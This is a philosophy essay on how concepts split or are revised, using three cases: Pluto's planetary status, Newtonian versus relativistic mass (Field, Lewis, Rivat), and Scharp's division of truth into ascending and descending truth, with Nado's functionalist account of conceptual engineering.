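In *Pluto and the Platypus*, Slater points out that the finds that led to the vote concerned Pluto's neighbours and revealed nothing new about Pluto itself. They left astronomers with a choice between slightly fewer planets and many more, and both options were consistent with the facts. Slater therefore disagrees with Brown, who has said that Pluto "had been wrong all along" as a planet, as if astronomers had discovered a mistake. He also argues that the choice was not arbitrary, because norms of classification guide such choices, and people can defend or criticise these norms by asking how well they serve the aims of a science.

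One of Slater's norms is to avoid categories with very few members. He argues that classifications should convey information, and that a system with nearly as many categories as objects conveys hardly any. The platypus has fur and produces milk, but it also lays eggs and has a poison spur. Naturalists eventually put it with the mammals instead of giving it and the echidna a class of their own. Astronomers similarly called Pluto a planet despite its small size and tilted orbit. It was even less like a comet or an asteroid, and they had no other group for it until they discovered the Kuiper Belt.

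Slater doesn't think this norm required anyone to remove Pluto from the planets. If explorers found several new relatives of the elephant, nobody would conclude that elephants are not mammals. Brown argued that Pluto belongs to a vast population and should be classified with it. Slater objects that "population" can mean either things in one place or things of one kind. "Siberian megafauna" describes where certain large animals live, and "Kuiper Belt object" may likewise describe only where something is.

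Another of Slater's norms is to favour stable features, and the third condition fits it rather badly. Debris crowded the orbits of the inner planets early on, so Earth presumably became a planet only when the debris had gone, without any change in Earth itself. A large enough intruder could in principle end Earth's planethood, although the gravity of the giant planets makes this unlikely. Slater does not go as far as Stern, who holds that only a body's own properties should count. Biologists classify a platypus by its ancestry, which is not a property of its body, because nothing that happens to the animal can alter it.

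The week in Prague is good evidence that Slater is right about discovery. Nobody learned anything important about the solar system between 16 and 24 August, yet the official number of planets was going to be twelve and ended up as eight. His positive account is harder to confirm. The norm against lonely categories explains why Pluto remained a planet before 1992, but astronomers then spent fourteen years finding similar objects before anyone voted. If Metzger is right, astronomers also went on calling asteroids planets for about a century after there were enough of them to form a category of their own. Slater can reasonably reply that a norm only inclines people towards a choice and that other norms may outweigh it, but then almost any history would be compatible with his view.

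A simpler preference for few planets explains more of what happened. Catherine Cesarsky, who became the Union's president at the meeting, later said it would have been very difficult to keep changing the number as new bodies turned up. Slater dismisses this, comparing it to wishing there were only five elements. It is a weak scientific reason, but most people who use the word "planet" are not scientists, and they mainly want it for naming the principal members of the solar system. A list of eight is better for that than a list of 150 that will keep growing.

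### What a vote can settle

Stern also objects to the vote itself. He says that scientists do not vote on relativity or evolution, and that a hundred Nobel laureates could not make the sky green by voting for it. He is right that votes don't settle facts, but the members in Prague were voting on how to use a word, and a committee can decide that. Chemists' committees did so for "element" in the 1920s, and chemists accepted the result, probably because nearly all of them needed the same concept.

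Runyon and Stern's better argument is that one group of scientists should not define a word for another. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, metallurgists do not, and neither group objects. Runyon and Stern recommend the same tolerance for "planet". By their own standard, astronomers who study orbits may use the Union's definition but not impose it, and Stern is equally wrong to tell the public that the question is settled in Pluto's favour.

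Critics often mention how few people took part. The Union had about 9,000 members, but the resolution that made Pluto the prototype of a new category passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. IAU rules required only a majority of those present, few of whom were planetary scientists. Within five days, more than 300 planetary scientists and astronomers had signed a petition against the definition. In October the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), the American society for the field, said that many astronomers were happy with the definition but that planetary scientists definitely did not all agree. A bigger turnout might have changed the result, but the two groups would still have had different needs.

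The vote settled some questions of official usage. The Union controls official names, and it soon gave one to Eris, which until then had only a temporary designation. Pluto received the number 134340 in the catalogue of minor planets, and NASA announced that it would follow the new terms. The vote did not settle usage in scientific journals. Metzger said in 2021 that planetary scientists "pretty much just ignore" the definition, and Stern says that the great majority of them use the geophysical one. Neither claim is easy to check. The 119 papers show that the geophysical usage is long established, but advocates of that usage collected them, and the figure doesn't show how common the usage is without a count of papers that use the word differently.

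The predictive reading of the purpose rule works fairly well for each group of scientists, since each has kept the word for the concept closer to its own work, but it doesn't predict what everyone else will do. When the experts disagreed, the schoolteachers and publishers who defer to them about planets followed the group that had an official body and a published definition. If the planetary scientists had held a formal vote first, schools might well be teaching something else.

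Other authorities have tried to influence the word too. New Mexico's legislature declared Pluto a planet whenever it passes overhead, and in 2024 Arizona made it the state planet. At a Senate committee hearing on 28 April 2026, a senator from Kansas, where Tombaugh grew up, asked NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, about Pluto. Isaacman said that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet ...", that NASA was working on papers that might lead scientists to revisit the question, and that he wanted Tombaugh to get the credit he deserved. There was also talk of an executive order by President Trump, but Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet* (2026) pointed out that the Union, not the president, sets such standards. A president could presumably tell NASA what to write on its own website. In June Pearson reported that the Union showed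 no sign of wanting to reopen the matter.

Isaacman's reason is unrelated to either science. Tombaugh found Pluto whatever we call it, and finding the first known member of the Kuiper Belt is arguably a greater achievement than finding a ninth planet. Several scientists were more annoyed by the timing, because Isaacman was at the hearing to defend a budget that would cut NASA's science funding by nearly half.

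In *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet*, published on the twentieth anniversary of the vote, Brown (2026) asks readers whether the Moon is a planet. If it isn't, he argues, then orbits matter, and Pluto is not a planet either. Without any condition about orbits, he says, we would also have to count as planets the asteroid Ceres, 17 moons of other planets and between 10 and 200 bodies in the Kuiper Belt. Stern accepts this consequence. Readers who don't can still keep Pluto and exclude the Moon, as the draft of 16 August did by ruling out satellites. That is a condition about orbits, so Brown is right that most people care about them, but Pluto meets this condition and fails a different one.

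Brown also told Pearson that nobody had talked about the geophysical definition until after Pluto's demotion. This is wrong, or at least a large exaggeration. The draft by the Union's own committee relied on roundness, and Stern had coined the term "dwarf planet" in 1991 for small planets that he expected astronomers to find in large numbers. He modelled it on "dwarf star", which refers to a kind of star, so the term implied that dwarf planets were a kind of planet.

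Scientific American argued in its reply to Isaacman that "planet", like "continent", is a useful but imprecise word that nobody should try to define. Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, quotes the planetary scientist Paul Byrne, who counts all the dwarf planets as planets but accepts that the argument is partly semantic. Astronomers who study other stars may find it harder to set the question aside. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a system reported that July in which a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter circles a brown dwarf every 171 days, while the brown dwarf circles a star. This world is plainly a planet under the geophysical definition, but astronomers who classify bodies by their orbits have not decided whether it is a planet or a moon.

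## Mass: what a word referred to before it split

Physicists around 1880 used "mass" much more strictly than astronomers used "planet", a word applied so loosely that nobody can say which of today's concepts they had in mind. Isaac Newton's mechanics specified exactly how a body's mass affects its motion, and physicists could measure mass very accurately. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) then replaced Newton's single quantity with two. Either could have kept the name, and philosophers still disagree about which of them, if either, Newton was referring to.

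### One body, two masses

A body's momentum is a measure of how hard it is to stop. In Newton's mechanics, momentum equals mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same for every observer, however fast the observer is moving. In relativity, no single quantity can satisfy both statements. A body cannot reach the speed of light, *c*, but there is no limit to its momentum, so momentum has to grow faster than velocity does. The correct formula is

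*p* = γ*mv*, where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The factor γ (gamma) is 1 for a body at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches *c*. The quantity *m* is the body's invariant mass, also called its proper mass or rest mass, and γ*m* is its relativistic mass.

Suppose a body with an invariant mass of 1 kg passes an observer on the ground at 0.6*c*. Then *v*²/*c*² is 0.36, the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and γ is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The relativistic mass is 1.25 kg, and the momentum is 1.25 × 0.6, or 0.75 kg times the speed of light. Multiplying the invariant mass by the velocity would give only 0.6. So "momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass. But observers who are moving differently get different values for the relativistic mass of the same body:

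| Observer | Speed of the body | Invariant mass | Relativistic mass | Momentum (kg × *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling with the body | 0 | 1 kg | 1 kg | 0 |
| On the ground | 0.6*c* | 1 kg | 1.25 kg | 0.75 |
| Flying towards the body at 0.6*c* | 0.88*c* | 1 kg | 2.125 kg | 1.875 |

(Speeds do not simply add in relativity, so the last observer measures 0.88*c*, not 1.2*c*.) "Mass is the same for every observer" is therefore true only of invariant mass. Each observer can calculate it by squaring the relativistic mass, subtracting the square of the momentum and taking the square root. The result is 1 both for the observer on the ground, √(1.25² − 0.75²), and for the one flying towards the body, √(2.125² − 1.875²).

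Other Newtonian beliefs about mass are also false of invariant mass, relativistic mass, or both. If two 1 kg lumps of putty collide head-on at 0.6*c* each and stick together, they form a lump at rest with an invariant mass of 2.5 kg, because it contains the energy of their motion. The relativistic masses add up as Newton would have expected (1.25 + 1.25), but the invariant masses do not. Newton's second law, in the textbook form that force is mass times acceleration, fails for both quantities. At 0.6*c*, a 1 kg body resists a sideways push as if it had a mass of 1.25 kg, and a push from behind as if it had a mass of 1.95 kg. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, notes that Einstein defined separate transverse and longitudinal masses in 1905 but later avoided the concept of relativistic mass.

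Nobody could have noticed any of this at the speeds Newton dealt with. The Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. For a kilogram moving that fast, the two masses differ by five millionths of a gram.

### Field's argument

One response is that "mass" refers to something different in relativity than it did in Newton's physics. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, collects the best-known statements of this view. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that "Newtonian mass is conserved; Einsteinian is convertible with energy", and concluded that the two words do not refer to the same thing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend pointed out that mass in Newton's physics is a property a body has by itself, whereas in relativity it depends on the body's motion relative to an observer. But if Newton's word could refer only to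 a quantity with all the properties he gave it, it referred to nothing, since no such quantity exists. A Newtonian who said that the Sun has more mass than the Earth would then not have said anything true.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, the American philosopher Hartry Field (1973) proposed that "mass" referred to something real, but not determinately. Relativistic mass fits Newton's belief about momentum, while invariant mass fits his belief that mass is the same for every observer. Anyone who claims that he meant one of the two has to explain why the belief it fits should count for more. Both beliefs were central to the theory, and Newton had no reason to rank them because he did not know that they conflicted. The experiments of the time involved bodies too slow to decide between the two masses. The causal theory of reference cannot decide between them either, because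 every sample Newton could have pointed to had both an invariant and a relativistic mass.

Field concluded that Newton's word partially denoted both quantities. A term partially denotes each of several things when nothing makes it refer to one of them rather than the others. This differs from the ambiguity of "bank", because people who use that word normally mean either a riverside or a business, and Newton had no such distinction in mind. It also differs from open texture, which concerns cases nobody has foreseen, because both masses were present in the most familiar cases. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) lists Field's view with several negative views of reference but describes it as less sweeping. W. V. Quine, for example, thought there was no fact about whether a word in an unfamiliar language refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Field made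 his claim only about certain terms.

The proposal comes with a rule for deciding which sentences are true. An admissible assignment gives the word one of the things that it partially denotes. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For three Newtonian sentences, the results are:

| Sentence | "Mass" as invariant mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Result |
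|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth. | true | true | true |
| Force is always mass times acceleration. | false | false | false |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |

"Mass is the same for every observer" is also neither true nor false. But joining it to the sentence about momentum with "and" produces a false sentence, because each assignment makes one half false. This seems the right result for Newton's mechanics, because Einstein showed that the two principles could not both be true, and there may be no answer as to which one was the mistake. It does mean that a statement can be false when neither of its two parts is, and some people will find that odd enough to look for a single referent.

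Field later suggested that the problem is general. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, he remarks that Newton had in effect discovered the same sort of indeterminacy in "heavier than", which could mean having more mass or more weight. For example, a 2 kg block on the Moon has more mass than a 1 kg block on Earth but weighs only about a third as much. Einstein then found an indeterminacy in "more massive than". A 1.1 kg body at rest has more invariant mass than the 1 kg body moving at 0.6*c*, but less relativistic mass. Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions we now miss.

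Another philosopher, Steve Leeds, accepts that terms in past theories can be indeterminate but denies that we can sensibly say this of our own terms. Field traces this denial to the view that sentences such as "if mass exists, 'mass' refers to mass and to nothing else" are true more or less by definition. On that view, we can call Newton's word indeterminate, but Newton could not sensibly have done so. This is hard to accept, since nothing about Newton's use of the word changed when Einstein published. Newton could have suspected that his word might be indeterminate between two quantities, even though he could not have said which two.

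### Lewis on roles and ties

Another American philosopher, David Lewis, had already given a general account of how theories give meaning to new words. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) treats a theory as one long sentence and replaces each new term with a variable. For mass, the result would be roughly: "There is a quantity *x* such that *x* is the same for every observer, *x* times velocity is momentum, the *x* of two lumps of putty that stick together is the sum of their separate *x*s", and so on. These requirements make up the role of mass in the theory, and "mass" names whatever fills that role. The definition uses only words that people already understood, such as "velocity".

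If exactly one thing fills the role, the word names it, and if nothing comes close, the word names nothing. Lewis's example of a word that names nothing is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. In 1970 he also allowed that a word might name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, if it comes near enough, but he set this complication aside. He gave it more weight in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), where he applied the method to words for mental states. A state that deserves a name only imperfectly can still have it, and there is no sharp line between near enough and not near enough. He thought it indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", an early name for oxygen, refers to oxygen or to nothing. *Naming the Colours* (1997) puts the qualification in the definition itself, so that "entropy" names the quantity that does what thermodynamics says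 it does, "or near enough".

In 1970 Lewis held that if several things fill a role equally well, the word names none of them. Any choice between them would be arbitrary, and he saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope for theories that only one set of things satisfies. He was therefore willing to call a theory false if several sets satisfied it. He suggested testing this view by finding out what people would say if they came to believe that a theory was satisfied by several sets. But by 1994 he thought it might be better, at least sometimes, to treat the name as ambiguous in reference, an idea he credited to Field. He compared such names to the phrase "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

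Neither quantity fills Newton's role perfectly, so mass is at most a tie between two imperfect fillers, whereas the ties Lewis first considered were between perfect ones. For imperfect fillers, in 1970 he mentioned only the case where a single one is nearest, and extending his treatment of ties to mass would leave the word "mass" without a referent. A Newtonian who said that the Sun has more mass than the Earth would then have failed to say anything true, as on the view that relativity changed the subject. The 1994 view avoids this and largely agrees with Field's. Lewis's test is not much help, because physicists call Newton's mechanics false, strictly speaking, on the grounds that nothing satisfies it exactly, not that two things come equally close.

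Whether there is a tie depends on how much each part of the role counts. Counting the principles that each quantity satisfies will not settle the matter, because anyone can turn one principle into three by stating it in more detail. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) regards a related problem as the chief difficulty with such definitions. A theory contains many assumptions, and there seems to be no way to settle which of them help to define a term.

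The purpose of a concept might determine what its word referred to, if we gave more weight to the parts of the concept's role that people relied on most. Hendry's argument about "element" works roughly like this, because nuclear charge explains far more of the behaviour that Lavoisier wanted to explain than atomic weight does. But the same approach fails for mass. Newtonians used the concept mainly to predict how bodies move when forces act on them. Until physicists began to experiment with fast electrons around 1900, the two successor quantities would have given predictions too close for anyone to tell apart by measurement. Both served the old concept's purpose equally well, even though that purpose was quite definite, so on the historical reading the purpose rule doesn't determine what "mass" referred to.

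### The case for invariant mass

Other philosophers, including John Earman and Arthur Fine in *Against indeterminacy* (1977), have denied that the word was indeterminate. The most direct alternative to Field's view is that "mass" always meant invariant mass. Newton thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body, which belongs to the body whether or not it is moving. Of the two relativistic quantities, only invariant mass is independent of motion in this way. On this account, physicists after 1905 were still studying the same property and had learned surprising things about it, such as its connection with energy. Feyerabend's contrast between a property of the body and a relation to an observer then disappears, because it applies only to relativistic mass.

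A defender of this view can even keep the principle about momentum. According to relativity, a moving clock runs slow. While one second passes on the ground, only 0.8 seconds pass on a clock travelling with our body at 0.6*c*. In that time the body covers 0.6 of the distance light travels in a second, so it covers 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, of that distance per second of its own time. Multiplying this by the invariant mass of 1 kg gives 0.75, which is the correct momentum. So momentum is invariant mass times velocity, if "velocity" means distance covered per second of the body's own time.

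This removes much of the advantage that relativistic mass seemed to have, but it raises the same question about the word "velocity". Newton did not distinguish the body's time from the observer's, and at low speeds his use of "velocity" fits a definition based on either one equally well. The lumps of putty are also a problem for invariant mass. If mass is a quantity of matter, two lumps that stick together should have the sum of their masses, but their combined invariant mass is half a kilogram more. Invariant mass is probably the better candidate overall, because it has the property that Newton's idea of matter most obviously required, but it still doesn't fit a good deal of his theory.

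Hindsight is also a danger. *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* (Thorsteinsson 2017) raises this difficulty for Philip Kitcher's theory of reference, because the historian selects the beliefs that supposedly fixed what a term referred to, but people at the time made no such selection. To avoid the problem, Thorsteinsson turns to partial reference, which Field proposed and Christina McLeish developed. The danger applies to mass because invariance now looks like the essential part of Newton's concept, and most physicists today learn to use "mass" for the invariant quantity. Someone who had learned from an older textbook that mass increases with speed might have found it just as natural to treat the momentum principle as essential.

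Norton defends continuity without choosing between the two quantities. He argues that a term can keep its reference despite many errors if there is nothing else nearby for it to refer to. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, both theories assign the Moon almost exactly the same mass at low speeds, and Norton takes this to be enough for them to refer to the same property. His argument works against Kuhn, who needs Newtonian mass to be some third thing. But it does not answer Field, because Norton treats relativistic physics as having one candidate when it has two. For a slow body the two candidates are extremely close together, so by Norton's own reasoning a small error could change which one the word refers to.

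### Reference within a theory's range

In *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, Rivat (2025) proposes that a term can refer only to something that can be specified within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. He adds this restriction to the philosopher Stathis Psillos's account, in which a term refers to a thing if people introduced the term for the cause of some phenomena and the thing fits the theory's central explanation of them. For Rivat, only the parts of the explanation that belong to the theory's accurate range help determine what the term refers to.

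One of his examples is the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s Ernest Rutherford explained why some particles bounced back from thin metal foil by supposing that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. His experiments could not reveal what was inside it, so on Rivat's account "atomic nucleus" referred to the compact charge as a whole, not to individual neutrons. By contrast, "ether" referred to nothing. Nineteenth-century physicists described the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, as having a fine mechanical structure far below anything they could test.

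Rivat does not discuss "mass", but his treatment of gravity suggests how the proposal would apply to it. Newton described gravity as a force acting across space, and general relativity describes it as the curvature of space-time. Rivat argues that Newton's term still refers to a real relation between distant, slow-moving bodies, because whatever physicists discover about gravity under more extreme conditions makes only a negligible difference to that relation. Newton's formula for momentum is similar. At low speeds, the relativistic formula is approximately

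*p* = *mv*(1 + *v*²/2*c*²).

We can treat the correction in brackets as an increase in the body's mass, which gives relativistic mass, or as a change in the law of momentum, which leaves the mass invariant. Where Newton's mechanics is accurate, the correction is too small to matter, so we don't need to choose. "Mass" would then refer to a property of slow bodies, which we describe without distinguishing the two quantities. Within this range, momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer. This explains why calculations that relied on both principles worked so well, which is an advantage over Field's view, on which neither principle is true.

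But the range depends on how much accuracy we demand. If we accept an error of one part in a thousand, Newton's formula works up to about 13,000 kilometres a second, and a stricter standard lowers that limit. Rivat accepts that somebody has to choose a reasonable standard. Field could also insist that a slow body has two masses, however close their values are. We can specify both within the range, so Rivat's restriction would exclude neither, and the word "mass" would be indeterminate again. Rivat is willing to count coarse, non-fundamental things as real, so he would presumably reply that slow bodies have a single property here.

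Hao argues in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a causal description can remain exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) uses mass to illustrate a more modest result, that the expressions responsible for an old theory's success correspond, under certain conditions, to expressions in the new theory. This is compatible with Field's view, because one old expression might correspond to two new ones. None of these proposals makes Newton's word refer to one successor rather than the other, so they leave open which should have the word now.

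### How physicists chose

For much of the twentieth century "mass" stayed ambiguous among physicists, and readers had to work out from context which quantity it referred to. In 1948 Einstein advised the writer Lincoln Barnett not to speak of the mass of a moving body, because "no clear definition can be given" for it. The formula γ*m* is clear enough, so he may have meant that it does not measure any single thing we would want to call mass. For example, it gives a body's resistance to a sideways push but not to a push from behind. Petkov quotes this advice in an account of the controversy that followed a 1987 paper by Carl Adler. In 1989 the Russian physicist Lev Okun began a series of articles against relativistic mass, which Petkov thinks were very influential.

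Peter Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that over the previous fifteen years more and more physicists had stopped using relativistic mass and used "mass" for the invariant quantity alone. Brown attributes the change to standard practice in particle physics and to arguments in journals about which definition would be more logical and less confusing to beginners.

Particle physicists preferred invariant mass because they identify particles partly by their masses. Every electron has the same invariant mass, but in a large accelerator an electron's relativistic mass can be more than a hundred thousand times greater. Physicists also need invariant mass to identify particles that decay before reaching a detector. Suppose the putty collision happens in reverse, so that a lump at rest bursts into two 1 kg pieces, each moving at 0.6*c*. We can work out from the pieces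 alone that their relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kg and their momenta cancel out, so the lump must have had an invariant mass of 2.5 kg.

Physicists also lost very little by giving up the other use of the word. A body's relativistic mass is its total energy divided by *c*², so anyone who needs the quantity can talk about energy instead. If physicists had kept "mass" for the relativistic quantity, they would have had two words for nearly the same thing and would still have needed a name for the invariant one. Defenders of relativistic mass can answer that it preserves Newton's formula for momentum and gives students an intuitive reason why nothing can be pushed up to the speed of light. But it also suggests that a fast body contains more matter, and students who put it into *F* = *ma* get the wrong answer.

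These reasons concern purpose, so the predictive reading of the rule is partly right about mass. But they concern what physicists and teachers need now, not what Newtonians needed, and those needs took most of a century to change how physicists used the word. Meanwhile, physicists managed with an ambiguous word because anyone who knew a body's speed could convert one mass into the other. This fits Novick's claim that scientists tidy up a concept only when it causes serious confusion. The outcome also depended on which physicists had most use for the word. If teachers of elementary mechanics had cared more about keeping Newton's formula for momentum, and there had been fewer particle physicists, "mass" might still refer to both quantities.

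## Truth: a proposed split, and the view that purposes limit revision

Philosophers sometimes propose splitting a concept on purpose, whereas physicists did not set out to divide Newton's concept of mass. In *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, Kevin Scharp blames a paradox about 2,300 years old on the concept of truth and recommends that theorists replace truth with two new concepts. Since Scharp designed them, we know exactly what each takes over from the old concept, and neither has a better claim to the word "true".

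### The liar paradox

"True" seems to obey two rules. We may infer from any sentence that it is true, and we may infer a sentence from the claim that it is true. For example, we may infer that "snow is white" is true if snow is white, and vice versa. We can call the first the ascent rule and the second the descent rule, because logicians think of a claim about a sentence as one level above the sentence.

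Now let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Suppose that L is true. By the descent rule, L is not true. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so we must give it up and conclude that L is not true.
2. But "L is not true" is L itself, so we have just proved L. By the ascent rule, L is true.

We have now proved that L is not true and that L is true. The argument uses each rule once and fails if either is removed.

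Many logicians respond by restricting one of the rules or weakening the logic. Scharp thinks the reasoning contains no mistake. In his view, certain principles make a concept the concept it is, and the principles for truth lead to contradictions. Someone who derives the paradox is therefore using the concept correctly, and the concept itself is defective.

The defect hardly matters in everyday conversation, but it matters in semantics, the study of what sentences mean. A popular kind of theory explains a sentence's meaning by stating the condition under which it is true. For "snow is white", the condition is that snow is white. For L, the condition is that L is not true, so a theory that covers all of English contradicts itself.

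### Ascending and descending truth

Scharp's remedy is to split the two rules between two concepts. Ascending truth obeys only the ascent rule, and descending truth obeys only the descent rule. We can still construct a liar sentence for each concept, but neither sentence produces a contradiction.

Let A be the sentence "A is not ascending true", and suppose that A is not ascending true. This supposition is A itself, so by the ascent rule A is ascending true, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore, A is ascending true. Going further would require inferring A from its ascending truth, and no rule allows this.

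Let D be the sentence "D is not descending true". If D were descending true, the descent rule would give us a contradiction, so D is not descending true. This conclusion is D, so we have proved D. But no rule lets us conclude that D is descending true.

| | Truth | Ascending truth | Descending truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent rule | yes | yes | no |
| Descent rule | yes | no | yes |
| Its own liar sentence | is true and not true | is ascending true | is not descending true |

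These two arguments don't rule out trouble from other sentences. To do that, logicians need a proof of relative consistency, which shows that a theory of the two concepts is consistent if some theory we already trust is consistent. Scharp mentions such a proof as one of the tasks in a project like this.

The two concepts suit different jobs. People often use "true" to endorse statements without repeating them. If someone says that everything a witness said is true, and the witness said there was a red car, the speaker has to accept that there was a red car. This step uses the descent rule, so only descending truth can do this job. People also use "true" to reject statements. If someone says that the witness's remark about a red car is not true, we infer that there was no red car, because by the ascent rule a red car would have made the remark true. This job requires ascending truth. Scharp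 is mainly interested in explaining what sentences mean, and he uses the two concepts together to do it.

We can ignore the difference between ascending and descending truth for most sentences. Every descending truth is also an ascending truth, because the descent rule lets us infer the sentence itself and the ascent rule then lets us infer that it is ascending true. Only unusual sentences such as A and D are ascending true without being descending true. Scharp says his theory agrees with traditional semantics wherever traditional semantics gives coherent results, much as a new scientific theory agrees with the one it replaces. He thinks the concept of truth, like Newton's concept of mass, is good enough for nearly everything except certain technical work, such as calibrating the atomic clocks on GPS satellites, for which we ought not to use Newton's concept.

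With the ordinary concept of truth, accepting a sentence and calling it true go together. A drawback of the split is that neither successor preserves this connection for every sentence. We proved D, so we should accept it, but it is not descending true. We also proved the negation of A, so we should reject A, but A is ascending true.

### Who gets the word

Each successor keeps one of the two rules, just as each of the two relativistic masses keeps one of Newton's principles. The fact that people endorse statements more often than they reject them would be a weak reason to give the word "true" to descending truth and abandon the other half of the word's use. Using "true" as an umbrella term for both successors wouldn't help either, because every descending truth is also an ascending truth, so the word would apply to exactly the ascending truths.

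Scharp gives the word to neither successor. He wants people to keep the old concept, defective as it is, because it causes no trouble in the vast majority of situations. Theorists would stop using it only for the purposes it serves badly.

This modesty also helps Scharp with a more basic doubt. The philosopher Matti Eklund has suggested that truth may be impossible to replace, because beliefs and assertions aim at it and we can hardly imagine believing or asserting with any other aim. In *Truth at the Limits of Conceptual Engineering*, Miyata-Sturm (2023) notes that Scharp's project would presumably fail if no other concept could play the role of truth. Miyata-Sturm finds two ways to turn Eklund's suggestion into an argument and rejects both. Some philosophers already hold that belief and assertion aim at something other than truth, so they can evidently imagine such a practice. The cases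 of A and D suggest that Eklund has a point about Scharp's successors, because someone aiming to believe only descending truths would have to avoid believing D even after proving it. But Scharp doesn't need either successor to guide belief in general if the old concept can still do so.

### Keeping a concept by keeping its purpose

Strawson objected that replacing everyday concepts with scientific ones changes the subject, and this objection seems to apply to Scharp too. Someone who wanted to understand truth may not be satisfied with a theory of the two concepts that replace it. Functionalists about concepts answer that a replacement addresses the original concern if it serves the same purposes as the concept it replaces.

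Jorem (2022), in *The good, the bad and the insignificant*, divides functionalism into two claims. The first is that a concept's purposes help to determine what makes it a good concept, and the second is that a revision is acceptable only if the new concept can still serve purposes that the old one served. Jorem illustrates this with two revisions of the concept of knowledge. Most philosophers agree that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, for instance when someone is right by luck. If we redefined knowledge as justified true belief, we would misclassify a few odd cases, but we could still use the word to give people credit for their beliefs. We would lose that use if we applied the word to every belief, true or false. This seems to explain why only the more extreme revision strikes us as absurd.

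Moderate functionalists, as Nado calls them, add that a concept remains the same concept, or at least keeps its topic, if it keeps its purpose. Michael Prinzing, who defended such a view in 2018, regards concepts as tools for thinking and holds that two concepts are the same if they have the same purpose. One of his examples is the can opener, which people can redesign as much as they like as long as it is still for opening cans. Similarly, a concept's extension can change without a change of subject if its purpose stays the same.

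Amie Thomasson similarly suggests that purposes may distinguish concepts better than exact extensions do. Sally Haslanger is harder to classify. In 2000 she proposed using "woman" for people whom others subordinate because of perceived female features, so that the word would help expose and fight this treatment. She was willing to stipulate new concepts if they served our purposes better, which does not require the old concept to survive. She later said that her approach did less to change language than to reveal changes in our practices that we might not have noticed.

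Splits cause difficulties for the moderate view. Prinzing lists several purposes of the concept of marriage, including tracking people's legal status, upholding a religious sacrament and picking out a special kind of exclusive romantic relationship. People disagree about these purposes so persistently that he suspects they have more than one concept of marriage under one word. If the purposes cannot be reconciled, he thinks reformers have to replace or eliminate the concept, because a revision would have to preserve all of them. By the same reasoning, neither of Scharp's successors is a revised concept of truth, since each serves only some of the old concept's purposes.

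Prinzing can accept this result, because he allows that people sometimes do well to replace a concept outright. When chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen, they changed the subject and were right to do so. He holds that the objection about changing the subject does not apply in such cases. Nado finds this exception unnecessary. She argues that replacing phlogiston also had to preserve something, because a chemist who proposed the concept of a carburettor as the replacement would not have succeeded. Chemists had to preserve the purpose, and they could do that without preserving the concept.

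### Nado's argument from fission

Nado uses a puzzle about Scharp's two concepts to show that a ban on changing the subject would rule out legitimate revisions.

1. Ascending truth and descending truth are different concepts. Calling D ascending true is not the same as calling it descending true, since only the first description is correct. Someone who switches between them changes the subject.
2. Suppose that neither successor changes the subject away from truth. Then both have the same subject as truth, and so the same subject as each other, which contradicts step 1.
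3. Suppose instead that only one of them changes it. Their claims are equally good, so nobody can say which one.
4. It seems, then, that both change the subject. If revisions must not do that, theorists may not replace truth with this pair of concepts.

The puzzle has the same form as the one about a surgeon dividing a person's brain. Nado rejects the ban on the replacement because she sees no good reason for it, whatever we decide about identity.

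A moderate functionalist could challenge step 2 by treating subjects as broad. Cappelen holds that people can talk about the same topic even when their terms differ somewhat in extension. Both successors might then have truth as their topic in a loose sense, as a cardiologist and a heart surgeon share a topic without making the same statements. This avoids the contradiction. But Scharp introduced the split to deal with sentences such as D, on which the two concepts give opposite results. A standard loose enough to ignore that difference gives theorists little guidance about which revisions to accept. The moderate could also say that the *pair* of concepts preserves the purpose of truth, though this is already most of Nado's view.

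Nado thinks many other revisions have the same problem. People sometimes merge two concepts into one, introduce a technical concept for a few specialised uses while keeping the old one for the rest, or replace a whole system at once. When biologists began to group species by complete branches of the tree of life, the new system as a whole still served to classify animals, but it contained no clear successor to "fish". Here it makes little sense to ask which new concept has inherited each old concept's purpose.

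On Nado's radical functionalism, engineers may therefore divide purposes among several concepts, combine them or drop them, as long as the new scheme still serves the purposes people need. She suggests asking whether the replacement serves every purpose of the old concept. If it doesn't, another concept may serve the missing purpose, or people may keep the old concept for some uses. Otherwise, the engineer must argue that the purpose is no longer needed or that the gains elsewhere are worth the loss.

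This is permissive, but it excludes some proposals. Suppose someone defines free will as the property of being an H2O molecule. The definition is precise and consistent, and it picks out a natural kind that exists, but it is useless as a replacement because it does nothing that people wanted from the concept of free will.

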